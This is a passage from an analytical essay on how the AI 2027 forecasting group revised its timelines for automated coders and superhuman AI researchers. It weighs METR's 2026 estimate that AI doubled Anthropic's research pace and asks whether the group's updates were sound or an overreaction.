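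Assuming steady doublings from one hour, Kokotajlo's old figures imply a wait of 69 months. The faster doubling reduces that to 50, and the lower requirement reduces it to 44. About three-quarters of the change comes from a measured trend, though part of that is due to METR's new way of measuring it. The rest comes from the lower requirement, which is based on one person's impression of one AI model. In the full forecasting model, which includes other factors, Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half. Lifland's moved from early 2032, slightly before his original December figure, to mid-2030.

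In August 2026 the group hardly changed its dates, but it added two ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. On those guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

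All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had made the estimates separately. The group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues had to explain a large surprise.

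### The November surprise

In autumn 2026 METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used these findings to derive the 1.7-fold acceleration. Even their most aggressive August model had given this less than a 4% chance, and it was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

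The surprise was about how much AI would speed up research, and the group had lowered its estimate of that in December. If METR is right, the improved model was less accurate than the old one on this point, even if it was better in other ways.

Lifland and colleagues updated their forecast by filtering their model's simulated futures, each of which has different values for the unknown quantities. They kept the futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those futures, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because in most of the futures that reached 1.7, the speed-up had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November.

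Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several relied on the same recent trend or on Anthropic's own reports, so they don't add much independent support. After weighing everything, all the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

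This kind of filter treats the 1.7 as if it were known. Suppose there was a 4% chance that the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and METR would report such a figure 60% of the time if the speed-up was that large and 15% of the time if it wasn't. A forecaster who saw the report should then raise the probability from 4% to only 14%, because most such reports would be wrong. The filter instead raises it to 100%. A forecaster with good reasons to distrust the August model should go higher than 14%, but only as far as those reasons justify.

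### How firm METR's estimate was

METR's staff estimated that the pace had about doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true increase was nearer 1.3-fold or threefold. Their estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The table uses results from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and assumes that AI caused 80% of the increase in each case.

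| Estimate from the index | Overall pace, relative to the earlier period | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 | 1.4–2.4 |
| Range across ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 | 1.1–2.5 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The last row would have surprised few people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR says the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

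Outsiders can't check most of the case for the higher figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations even for those who saw it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the redactions also cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

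She accepts the estimate and works out what it implies. AI companies improve their models partly by using more computing power for training, so to double the overall pace through better methods alone, methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, she thinks the speedup needed today is perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff had reported about twelve in informal polls.

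Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later doubted that labour had sped up this much. Under the assumptions of a model by Greenblatt, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to avoid going back from its latest models to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times, though GPT-5.2 was already useful and the comparison excludes its contribution.

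Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration, since a company has good reason to give its researchers more of it as they become more productive. If this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast even without further help from AI. If the two effects multiply, AI would be responsible for a speed-up of about 1.5, which is less extraordinary than 1.7 but still large.

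Even an exact measurement at Anthropic would not show how soon AI could outperform experts in fields other than AI research. People with long timelines often expect progress in those fields to depend on data that companies can't collect quickly. METR did not study this, so its findings are more relevant to the group's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher than to the group's estimate of a 35–65% chance that AI will beat experts at nearly everything before 2028.

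### Updating well or overreacting

The group's record can support the view that it updates well because it holds its forecasts loosely. It has moved its dates both later and earlier. The December delay hurt the credibility of a group known for a scenario set in 2027, and one reader wrote that such a large change had made them lose some trust in its forecasting. The group's move to earlier dates in 2026 was also a move away from the mistake Todd found in most forecasts, which was to expect AI to progress too slowly.

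Some of the changes were also smaller than they look. In December, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by mid-2032. If the probability between those dates is spread evenly, his chance for mid-2030 was about 34%. In April he raised it to 50%. This roughly doubled his odds, which takes less evidence than two monthly indicators provide in the two-group example.

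But the same history can look like overreaction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure the two later raised to 75%. By their own estimate, AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17% of what they had predicted. By November the group thought this effect was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may really have sped up research that abruptly, or the measurements may be too noisy to support a change of this size in nine months.

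How far the group should have updated in November depends on how much it should have trusted METR's report. Suppose someone had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving by the end of 2027 at 25%. With the likelihood ratios from the earlier example, they should move to 77% if they trust the report (a ratio of 10) and to 42% if they are sceptical of it (2.2). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are updating too far.

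He also makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people should have made many of these updates months earlier. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before he wrote about METR's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, a month before the group's August forecast. If so, the group may have held its August view too firmly, making the November jump a delayed correction. A late update can look like an overreaction because both produce a large change at once.

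Comparing each new forecast with the one it replaced would help to tell these explanations apart. The group could have its August and November models predict the same events in 2027, such as METR's next estimate for Anthropic, the same measure at other companies, and AI revenue. If the group updates well, the November model should usually be more accurate. If it overreacts, a forecast partway between the two should usually do better than the November model. For example, if the August model predicted a speed-up of 1.3 by May, the November model predicted 2.5, and the true figure was 1.8, the midpoint of 1.9 would be closer than either prediction.

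The group would also need to run its old models on new data whenever it changes its assumptions. Running the April 2025 model on the data available that December would show how far the evidence alone would have moved the date. The rest of the change would be due to the new model. Five sets of forecasts about one technology are too few for either comparison to settle much, and the general tests for excessive movement have the same limitation. The group would have to preserve its full distributions and keep its definitions unchanged over many more revisions, and someone without a stake in Anthropic would have to see the redacted evidence.
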